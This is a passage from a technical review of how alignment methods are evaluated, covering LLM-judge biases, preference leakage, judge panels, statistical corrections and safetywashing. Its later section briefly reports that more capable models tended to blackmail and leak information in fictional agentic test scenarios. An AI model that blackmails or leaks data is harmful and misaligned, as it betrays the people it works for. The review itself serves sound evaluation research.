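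A constant position advantage cancels out when researchers compare methods that all faced the same opponent from the same position. In Anand's experiment, however, the advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one system.

Arena-Hard reduces position bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves some noise. In Anand's audit of judged comparisons, only 15.9% of the papers reported controlling the order.

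Swapping the order of the answers can make a real lead look smaller. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in both orders on 20% of prompts, and the new model wins 60% of the others. Each of those 20% counts as half a win, so the new model's win rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58%. Swapping also doesn't remove biases about length, style or source, because these features of an answer don't change with its position.

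### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' answers can't distinguish these two causes, and uses trusted reference judgments to separate them.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for answer quality. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were also modestly more lenient towards answers from their own families, after accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

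Self-preference doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same models, and all three ranked GPT-4 Turbo first, Claude 3 Opus second and Mistral Large third.

### Preference leakage

In research on alignment methods, the judge rarely grades itself. More often, it grades a model whose training data was written or labelled by the judge or a related model, as when GPT-4 grades a model trained on UltraFeedback. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured whether this raises the model's score.

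They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, using SFT. Finally, they compared these "student" models in pairs, with the two models that had written their training data as judges. For student $i$, let $W_{ii}$ be its win rate under its own teacher, $W_{ij}$ its win rate under the other student's teacher, and $A_i$ the average of the two. The preference leakage score is

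$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score therefore equals the number of points by which the win rate changes when the other teacher judges. These are the average scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
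|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The judges' bias towards their own students is large whenever Gemini is one of the judges and close to zero otherwise. The near-zero result may mean that GPT-4o and Llama don't favour their own students, or that they have the same preferences. The experiment shows that the judges disagree in favour of their own students, but it had no human ratings to show which judge is right.

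For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair on Mistral, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the data:

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series as the judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Switching to an older judge from the same family therefore reduces the effect. But the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker, and less consistent verdicts could lower the score too.

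The score was 5.2% when the students learned through DPO, compared with 23.6% for SFT. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the learning method, but the teacher's role also changed. The teacher wrote the answers for SFT but only chose between answers for DPO, and its choices may pass on less of its style than its writing does. Even so, for evenly matched models, a score of 5.2% is a swing of about 5 points, as large as SimPO's average lead over DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

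If two methods use the same data, much of this advantage may cancel out. It won't cancel out if one method makes the model copy the teacher's style more closely, or if only the new method uses data from the judge's family. Mixing in other data reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the score rose with the share of teacher-written data, with no safe threshold.

Part of the leakage comes from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For this test, Gemini 2.0 replaced version 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. Removing the style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, so style control would probably leave some leakage. The judges could barely recognize their own students' answers, although a small classifier identified the right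 student 82.4% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that had no part in making the training data. This removes the direct link between the judge and the data, but not the biases that different families share. The judge's independence is also hard to verify, because many developers don't say which models' answers they trained on.

### Panels of judges

A panel averages the verdicts of several judges, which weakens any preference that only some of them have. If one judge in five favours models from its own family by 10 points, the panel's result shifts by only 2 points.

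In Anand's analysis, individual judges' tendencies to overrate particular systems add error with variance $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of judges, so adding judges reduces this error but adding prompts doesn't. When judges scored MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, Anand needed five current models as judges to reach a conventional standard of reliability. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, one was enough. The calculation can't distinguish a bias that all the judges share from a real difference between systems, so high reliability doesn't rule out a shared bias.

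Shared errors also make panels less informative than their size suggests. If errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ between judges, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 between the judges, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

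Using judges from different model families helps only partly. Anand found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, but mixed panels didn't need fewer judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. A panel of unrelated judges therefore reduces family preference but leaves much of any shared bias toward length or polish.

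### A learned correction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network to correct judges' verdicts without human labels. For each comparison, the network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when the judge is choosing the answer most like its own. The network adjusts the result and how much it counts towards each model's rating. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

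The researchers trained it on Arena-Hard and tested it on 100 new prompts with human ratings:

| Ratings | Spread between judges | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, one judge at a time | 194 | 0.65 |
| Corrected, one judge at a time | 71 | 0.81 |
| Corrected without the judge's own answer as input | 66 | 0.51 |
| Uncorrected average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

The correction reduces preferences peculiar to one judge, including a preference for its own answers. It is most useful to someone who can run only one judge for each new evaluation, since the plain average of all ten matched people's ratings better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the training may strengthen it. Agreement between judges is a poor test of such a correction, as the third row shows. Without the judge's own answer as an input,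 the judges agreed most closely, but their ratings matched people's less well than the uncorrected ratings did.

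## Re-judging the same models and checking judges against people

Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of each judge's quirks, but it doesn't correct other errors in the evaluation. Three groups have scored the same Llama-3-8B models on Arena-Hard v0.1. Two found that preference training greatly improved the models, and one found that it made them worse.

### Three evaluations of the same models

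The models are the Llama-3-Base SFT checkpoint and its preference-trained versions, which Meng and colleagues released in 2024 along with SimPO. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo. In February 2026, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used the released models as baselines and had GPT-4.1 judge them. *LSC-DPO* scored them again in October 2026, also with GPT-4.1. The opponent was always GPT-4-0314. These are the win rates, in percent:

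| Model | 2024, GPT-4 Turbo | February 2026, GPT-4.1 | October 2026, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 3.9 | 26.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 18.9 | 14.5 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| CPO | 5.8 or 11.6 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 or 10.3 | 14.4 | 7.7 |

Two rows have a choice of original scores because the SimPO paper gives different figures in different tables.

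DPO appears to raise the SFT model's score by 12.6 points in the original evaluation and 16.5 in February, but to lower it by 10.1 in October. SimPO leads DPO by 7.5 points in the original evaluation, trails it by 0.2 in February, and leads it by 3.8 in October.

Chance variation in the prompts is too small to explain the October result. The SFT model's 95% interval runs from 24.5% to 28.1%, and SimPO's from 18.4% to 22.2%. The SFT model also came first on the newer Arena-Hard v2.0, where the opponent was o3-mini. It scored 9.2%, compared with 2.3% for DPO and 1.8% for SimPO.

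*LSC-DPO* says that OpenAI has retired the original judge and that scores from newer judging set-ups may not be comparable with the old ones, so it leaves Arena-Hard out of its main results. But the change of judge can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also judged the February evaluation, in which the SFT model came last. The two GPT-4.1 evaluations differ by 22.5 points on the SFT model but almost agree on SimPO, whose score would also have risen if the judge had simply become more lenient.

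A change in how the judge weighs length doesn't fit the score changes either. In the original evaluation, the SFT model wrote the shortest answers and CPO the longest, yet they are the only two models whose scores rose between February and October.

### How to find the cause

Several other parts of the evaluation could have differed:

| Possible cause | How it could change the ranking | Test |
|---|---|---|
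| Generation settings | The original evaluation always took the most likely token. Random sampling or a low token limit may hurt some models more than others. | Generate answers with both groups' settings and compare them |
| Chat template | A model may answer badly if the markers around the user's message differ from those in its training. | Print the exact text each model received, then try both templates |
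| Checkpoint | One group may have loaded the wrong weights. | Compare the checksums of the files |
| Scoring code | Programs may count ties or clear wins differently. | Run both programs on the same saved verdicts |
| Judge version | The February paper names a dated version of GPT-4.1, while the October paper gives no date. | Judge the same saved answers with the dated version |

The way ties are counted can change win rates a good deal. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also reports win rates that count each tie as half a win, which raises the SFT model from 3.9% to 7.8%, DPO from 20.4% to 31.2% and SimPO from 20.2% to 32.5%. SimPO is then slightly ahead of DPO, but the SFT model is still far behind both, so a different rule for ties would not produce the October ranking by itself.

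A checkpoint mix-up is worth ruling out because 26.4% would be an ordinary score for a stronger model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 22.3% in the original evaluation. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, and loading the wrong SFT file would not explain why CPO's score rose too.

The quickest way to narrow down the causes is for the February and October groups to exchange saved answers, so that each group judges both sets:

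| | February judging and scoring | October judging and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| February answers | SFT scored 3.9 | not yet run |
| October answers | not yet run | SFT scored 26.4 |

If the SFT model scores high whenever the October answers are used, the cause is the settings, the template or the checkpoint. If it scores high whenever the October group does the judging, the cause is the judge or the scoring code. Reading a few dozen answers beforehand would take very little time and might reveal empty, repetitive or cut-off text.

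For now, the October score for the SFT model looks like the anomaly. The other two evaluations contradict it, and so do the models' results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Human votes also suggest that SimPO can help. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after Meng and colleagues trained it with SimPO. However, they used a different starting model and report no such test for DPO, so the votes do not show which method is better.

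### Retired judges and copied scores

When a company retires a model that served as a judge, nobody can repeat the original evaluation. The old scores remain comparable with one another because the same judge produced them all, but they can't be compared directly with scores from a new judge, even if the benchmark and the opponent are the same.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* shows how copying an earlier score could mislead. Its new method, MixDPO, uses the DPO loss on pairs with clearly different ratings and the SFT loss on the rest. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, 3.8 points below DPO. If the paper had copied DPO's original 15.9% instead of judging that model again, MixDPO would have appeared to be 0.7 points ahead.

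Adding a constant to the old scores would not solve the problem. Between the original evaluation and February 2026, DPO's score rose by 4.5 points and KTO's by 5.1, while SimPO's fell by 3.2.

The retirement also affects AlpacaEval 2, which used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rate of the released DPO model fell from 18.2% to 9.4% and SimPO's fell from 22.0% to 6.8%, so SimPO went from leading by 3.8 points to trailing by 2.6. But the change of judge did not always favour DPO. Between the versions trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's lead grew from 4.4 points to 5.2.

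The same judge can give different results under different settings. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Meng and colleagues' released models on AlpacaEval 2 with another of the benchmark's GPT-4 Turbo set-ups, one that agrees with people more often. DPO's score rose from 18.2% to 25.4% and KTO's from 14.2% to 24.7%, which cut DPO's lead from 4.0 points to 0.7. Newly generated answers could account for some of the change.

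On Arena-Hard, by contrast, their scores for every baseline except SimPO match a table in the SimPO paper to the decimal place. A new evaluation would be unlikely to reproduce them all, so the scores were probably copied. The scores for CPO and SLiC-HF are the lower of the two versions in the SimPO paper. If those are wrong, both papers contain the error.

Yoon and colleagues' method trains only on tokens that the model considers relatively unlikely, and they retrained its closest rival, SimPO. Starting from Llama-3-8B after SFT, their method scored 23.8%, which was 2.7 points above the retrained SimPO but only 0.4 points above SimPO's published score.

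Researchers can protect their results by publishing every model's answers, the judge's exact version and prompt, and its individual verdicts. Others can then judge all the answers again with a current model. An open-weight judge is safer still, since no company can withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Judging all the models again puts their scores on the same scale, but it does not show whether the judge agrees with people. Researchers can check this by having people label some of the comparisons and measuring how often the judge disagrees with their labels. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of the tested model's human-labeled wins that the judge also marks as wins. Its specificity $q_0$ is the share of the tested model's human-labeled losses that the judge also marks as losses.

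If people prefer the tested model in a share $\theta$ of comparisons, the judge will report a win rate of

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts wins that the judge recognizes, and the second counts losses that it mistakes for wins. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and also serves to correct for errors in medical tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

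The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with people's.

Suppose a judge scores Method A as winning 60% of its comparisons and Method B as winning 65%. The judge correctly labels 85% of the true wins for both methods, but it is biased toward the polished style of B's outputs, so it mislabels more of B's losses as wins.

| | Judge's win rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected win rate |
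|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.60 = 58.3% |
| Method B | 65% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 55.6% |

According to the judge, B leads by 5 points. After the correction, A leads by 2.8.

The correction reveals this only because people labelled comparisons for both methods. If the researchers had measured the error rates on A's answers alone and used them for both methods, B's corrected win rate would have been 0.40 / 0.60 = 66.7%, and its apparent lead would have grown to 8.3 points. With shared error rates, the corrected difference is always the judge's difference divided by $J$, so the correction can enlarge a false lead but never reverse it.

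### Why each method needs its own labels

Labelling only one model's answers is tempting because labels are expensive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, whose known answers make it possible to check the judge. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows $J$ for each combination:

| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma's answers | $J$ on Qwen's answers |
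|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's value of 0.09 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so its grades for Gemma may have contained almost no information. In the case study, as in the example, a comparison with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

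In simulations where the shared error rates were badly wrong for one model, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting a correction. Models whose values clearly differ can't share error rates, and sharing may be unsafe even when the values look similar, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

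Two models trained from one checkpoint may well make more similar errors than Gemma and Qwen, which come from different families. But alignment methods can change length, tone and formatting, all of which affect judges, so researchers need to check judges against people even when the models share a base.

### How many labels a correction needs

A corrected score is less precise than the judge's raw score appears to be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

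$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons that only the judge has scored. In a separate set, people labelled $m_1$ comparisons as wins for the tested model and $m_0$ as losses. Judging more prompts shrinks only the first term in the brackets, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels. Dividing by $J^2$ makes all three terms larger.

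For Method A, suppose the judge scores 805 prompts and people label another 200 chosen at random. The standard error is 1.7 points for the judge's raw win rate and 5.4 for the corrected one. The corrected 95% interval runs from about 48% to 69%. The narrower interval around the raw win rate is misleading because it ignores the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

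The researchers also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six models and estimated the judge's errors separately for each model from 10% of the votes. The correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to confirm a typical lead of a few points between two alignment methods.

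If people have to label some comparisons anyway, researchers could estimate the win rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even when the true win rate is 50% and the correction helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. The Rogan–Gladen correction can therefore remove bias and still be less precise than using the human labels alone.

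### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust for the prompts that people did not label. Fiedler writes the version known as PPI++ as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the win rate on the labelled prompts according to people, and $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the win rate on the same prompts according to the judge. $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's win rate on the much larger set that people did not label. Researchers calculate the weight λ from the data, and it is larger when the judge's verdicts track people's more closely.

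Suppose people prefer Method B in 54% of the labelled comparisons, and the judge prefers it in 63%. On the larger set, the judge prefers B in 65%, so the labelled prompts were slightly less favourable to B than the larger set. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 54 + 0.5 × (65 − 63) = 55%. The judge's tendency to overrate B largely cancels out because it raises both of the judge's win rates.

If λ is 0, the method ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. A bad judge therefore harms the estimate less than in the Rogan–Gladen formula, where a small $J$ makes the result unstable. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals stayed close to the intended 95% coverage even with poor judges.

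The table compares the approaches for the earlier example, in which Method A truly leads by 2.8 points. It assumes that people label a separate random sample for each method and that the judge scores an unlimited number of prompts.

| Approach | Standard error with 200 labels per method | Labels per method for a 2.8-point lead to be significant |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 points | about 2,400 |
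| PPI++ | 4.2 points | about 1,700 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.1 points | about 6,500 |

PPI++ saves about 29% of the labels here, while the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more than twice as many as simple counting.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does have one advantage, which is that it still works when the labelled comparisons have a different true win rate from the others, as Lee and colleagues show, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the true win rate is 50%, but the human labels come from an old set of comparisons where it is 25%. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge reports 60% on the current set and 45% on the old one. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 then gives 25 + (60 − 45) = 40%, which is 10 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of each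 new method's own comparisons.

### The limit on what a judge can save

With many judged prompts, the best choice of λ multiplies the variance from human labels by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.36 for Method A and 0.22 for Method B, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 36% for A and 22% for B. The reduction would exceed half only if $\rho^2$ were above 0.5.

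*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, on tests with right or wrong answers, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. A strong current judge could save more labels when grading an older 8B model, because the limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model.

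These corrections also treat people's verdicts as the truth, although people can make mistakes and disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues assume that researchers have settled such disagreements beforehand.

The number of human labels needed to check a result depends mainly on the size of the lead, and halving the lead quadruples that number. With the error rates in the example, checking a 10-point lead with PPI++ would take about 130 labels per method, compared with about 1,700 for the 2.8-point lead.

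## Statistical adjustment when the base models differ

Re-judging puts two models' scores on the same scale, but the models still started from different checkpoints. Applying both methods to one checkpoint would remove that difference, but this is impossible when a company keeps its weights private and often too expensive when the models are large. Researchers can instead adjust the existing scores. Every adjustment requires scores from the same evaluation and replaces a missing training run with an assumption about how that run would have turned out.

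### Gain over the start

The simplest adjustment is to compare each method's gain over its starting checkpoint, $S(m,c) - S_0(c)$, instead of its final score. This assumes that gaining a point is equally hard from either starting checkpoint. It also requires the starting checkpoint's score, which companies often don't publish for closed models.

A gain is also a net figure, the share of items a method gains minus the share it loses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B with the version trained further for use as an assistant, on 121,305 test items. Only the base version solved 14.5% of the items, and only the further-trained version solved 2.9%. The net loss of 11.6 points doesn't show that some items improved. A method with a net gain of zero could also have changed many answers, so papers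 should report both the gains and the losses.

A model's behaviour can also appear to change because training has damaged its capabilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning shifts each model from its own base, and flags the result if the model's capability score falls by more than 5 points. In its experiments, lost capability explained only a small part of the variation in the shifts.

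### Gain as a share of the room left

A rise from 90 to 95 may be harder to achieve than a rise from 40 to 55. The normalized gain allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$g = \frac{S(m,c) - S_0(c)}{S_{\max} - S_0(c)}$$

If the maximum score is 100, the first model closes 50% of the gap between its starting score and the maximum, and the second closes 25%. Comparing these shares assumes that a method closes the same share of the gap from any starting score.

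Normalized gain becomes unstable when the starting score is near the ceiling. If the starting model scores 98, a random error of 1 point in the final score changes the normalized gain by 50 percentage points. The true ceiling may also be lower than 100. If errors in the answer key limit a perfect model to 96, a rise from 90 to 93 closes half of the gap, not 30%. Losses are also a problem, because a 5-point fall counts as −8% from a starting score of 40 but −50% from a starting score of 90.

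Research on weak-to-strong generalization uses a related measure. It studies whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, train a large "student" on the small model's labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct labels to serve as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

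$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{weak}}}$$

A measured ceiling is more realistic than a perfect score, but it can be close to the weak model's score. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the weak model solved 11.4% of MATH-500 and the ceiling model solved 19.6%. On 500 problems, a student's score near 15% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing that by the 8.2-point gap between the weak and ceiling models gives a standard error of about 19 percentage points in PGR, even if the other two scores are exact.

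PGR is meaningless when the weak model outscores the ceiling, a case that *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks as invalid. With a weak score of 60, a ceiling of 58 and a student score of 59, PGR is 50%, although the student did worse than its supervisor. PGR also doesn't reflect the size of the gap. Recovering 80% of a 5-point gap adds 4 points, while recovering 40% of a 20-point gap adds 8.

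### Difference in differences

Economists often compare the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that was not. Applied to two alignment methods with different starts, this difference in differences is

$$\hat D = [S(m_1,c_1) - S_0(c_1)] - [S(m_2,c_2) - S_0(c_2)]$$

The quantity of interest is the lead that method $m_1$ would have over $m_2$ from the shared start $c_1$. Subtracting that lead from $\hat D$ leaves the error:

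$$[S(m_2,c_1) - S_0(c_1)] - [S(m_2,c_2) - S_0(c_2)]$$

The estimate is therefore correct only if $m_2$ would have added as many points to $c_1$ as it added to $c_2$. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It fails when there is a method-by-base interaction, counting "no further training" as a method.

Meng and colleagues' results for SimPO and DPO show how large the error can be, because they ran both methods from all four starting models. A reader who had only SimPO's score from one starting model and DPO's from another could have any of 12 pairings. When both methods started from the same model, SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 points.

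| What the reader compares | SimPO's apparent lead | Pairings in which DPO looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | −18.8 to 29.6 points | 5 of 12 |
| Gains | −1.2 to 12.0 points | 1 of 12 |
| Normalized gains | −5.0 to 18.0 percentage points | 3 of 12 |

Subtracting the starting score usually identifies the right winner here but estimates the lead poorly. Normalizing, which divides each gain by the remaining gap, is worse. Llama-3-Instruct had the highest starting score and also gained the most from both methods, so dividing by its smaller gap exaggerates its advantage.

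The choice of scale can reverse which method appears better. Suppose Method A raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, and Method B raises another's from 85% to 95%. A's gain is 10 percentage points larger. But A multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 and B by 3.4, so B's gain is larger on a logistic scale. Parallel trends generally do not hold on both scales.

Researchers can test the assumption that the older method adds the same gain to each base with little compute, by running that method on small open models related to each one. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO added about 5 points more to Llama-3-Base than to Mistral-Base, so a difference in gains between those two families could be wrong by that much even without random error.

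Random error is also larger than in an ordinary comparison, because the estimate combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the difference in differences has a standard error of 3.0 points. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports this kind of estimate suitably. It measures how much base models and their further-trained versions gain from 16 labelled examples on the same texts, and gives a confidence interval for the difference between the gains.

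### Regression on general capability

When nobody outside the company can test the starting checkpoint, one option is to ask whether the finished model is safer than others of similar ability. Researchers fit a line to the scores of many models:

$$S_i = a + b\,C_i + e_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the safety score of model $i$, $C_i$ is its capability score, and the residual $e_i$ is the distance above or below the line. Suppose the fitted line is 20 + 0.8 × capability:

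| | Capability | Expected safety | Actual safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 76 | 82 | +6 |
| Model B | 90 | 92 | 88 | −4 |

Model B has the higher safety score, but Model A does better for its level of capability. The 10-point difference between their residuals may not come entirely from A's alignment method, because residuals also include the effects of training data, decoding, the judge and chance. If residuals typically vary by 5 points, neither model's residual is unusual.

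Near the top of the safety scale, even a very good method can score only slightly above the line. The line predicts a safety score of 96 for a model with capability 95, so a perfect score of 100 would be only 4 points higher than predicted.

A more serious error arises if the alignment method lowers capability. Suppose training leaves a model's safety score at 82 but cuts its capability score from 80 to 70. The safety score expected from its capability then falls from 84 to 76, so its residual rises from −2 to +6 even though the model is no safer. Adjusting for the base model's capability avoids this error, provided someone can measure that capability.

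Noise in the capability scores flattens the fitted line, so the correction is too small and the most capable models keep part of their advantage.

### How far safety benchmarks track capability

The first large study of this relationship was *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This single capability score captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

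They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
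| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of chat answers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes on answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
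| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test. A method tested on a stronger base model should score higher on MT-Bench regardless of the method's merits, but the stronger base would not improve its sycophancy score.

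The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Another common measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines a calibration term with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, while root-mean-square calibration error includes only calibration.

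Ren and colleagues considered the rule that researchers should hold the model constant when they compare safety methods. They argue that later papers easily ignore such rules, and that benchmarks should separate safety from capability by design. This is a good reason to improve the benchmarks, but same-base comparisons are still worth making. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on one model. A benchmark can be useful for that purpose even if its scores correlate highly with capability across models.

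In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, the reader nostalgebraist objected that a diagram classifies benchmarks by both correlation and "slope", but the methods section never defines slope. The distinction matters for adjustment because a rank correlation discards the size of the differences between scores. If all models score between 80 and 82 on a benchmark, their ranking may follow capability perfectly, yet a stronger base can add no more than 2 points. The correlation can therefore suggest which benchmarks need adjusting, but not by how much.

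A correlation also does not show that capability caused the higher scores. Companies with the money to train the most capable models may also spend more on safety training. In that case, adjusting for capability would remove part of the effect of the safety training.

### Later tests on newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, mainly on benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Their capability score combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios.

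When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16 and the correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance, but a line fitted to one group of models is a risky basis for judging another.

Correlations across small groups of models are especially unreliable. With seven models, the researchers found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5.

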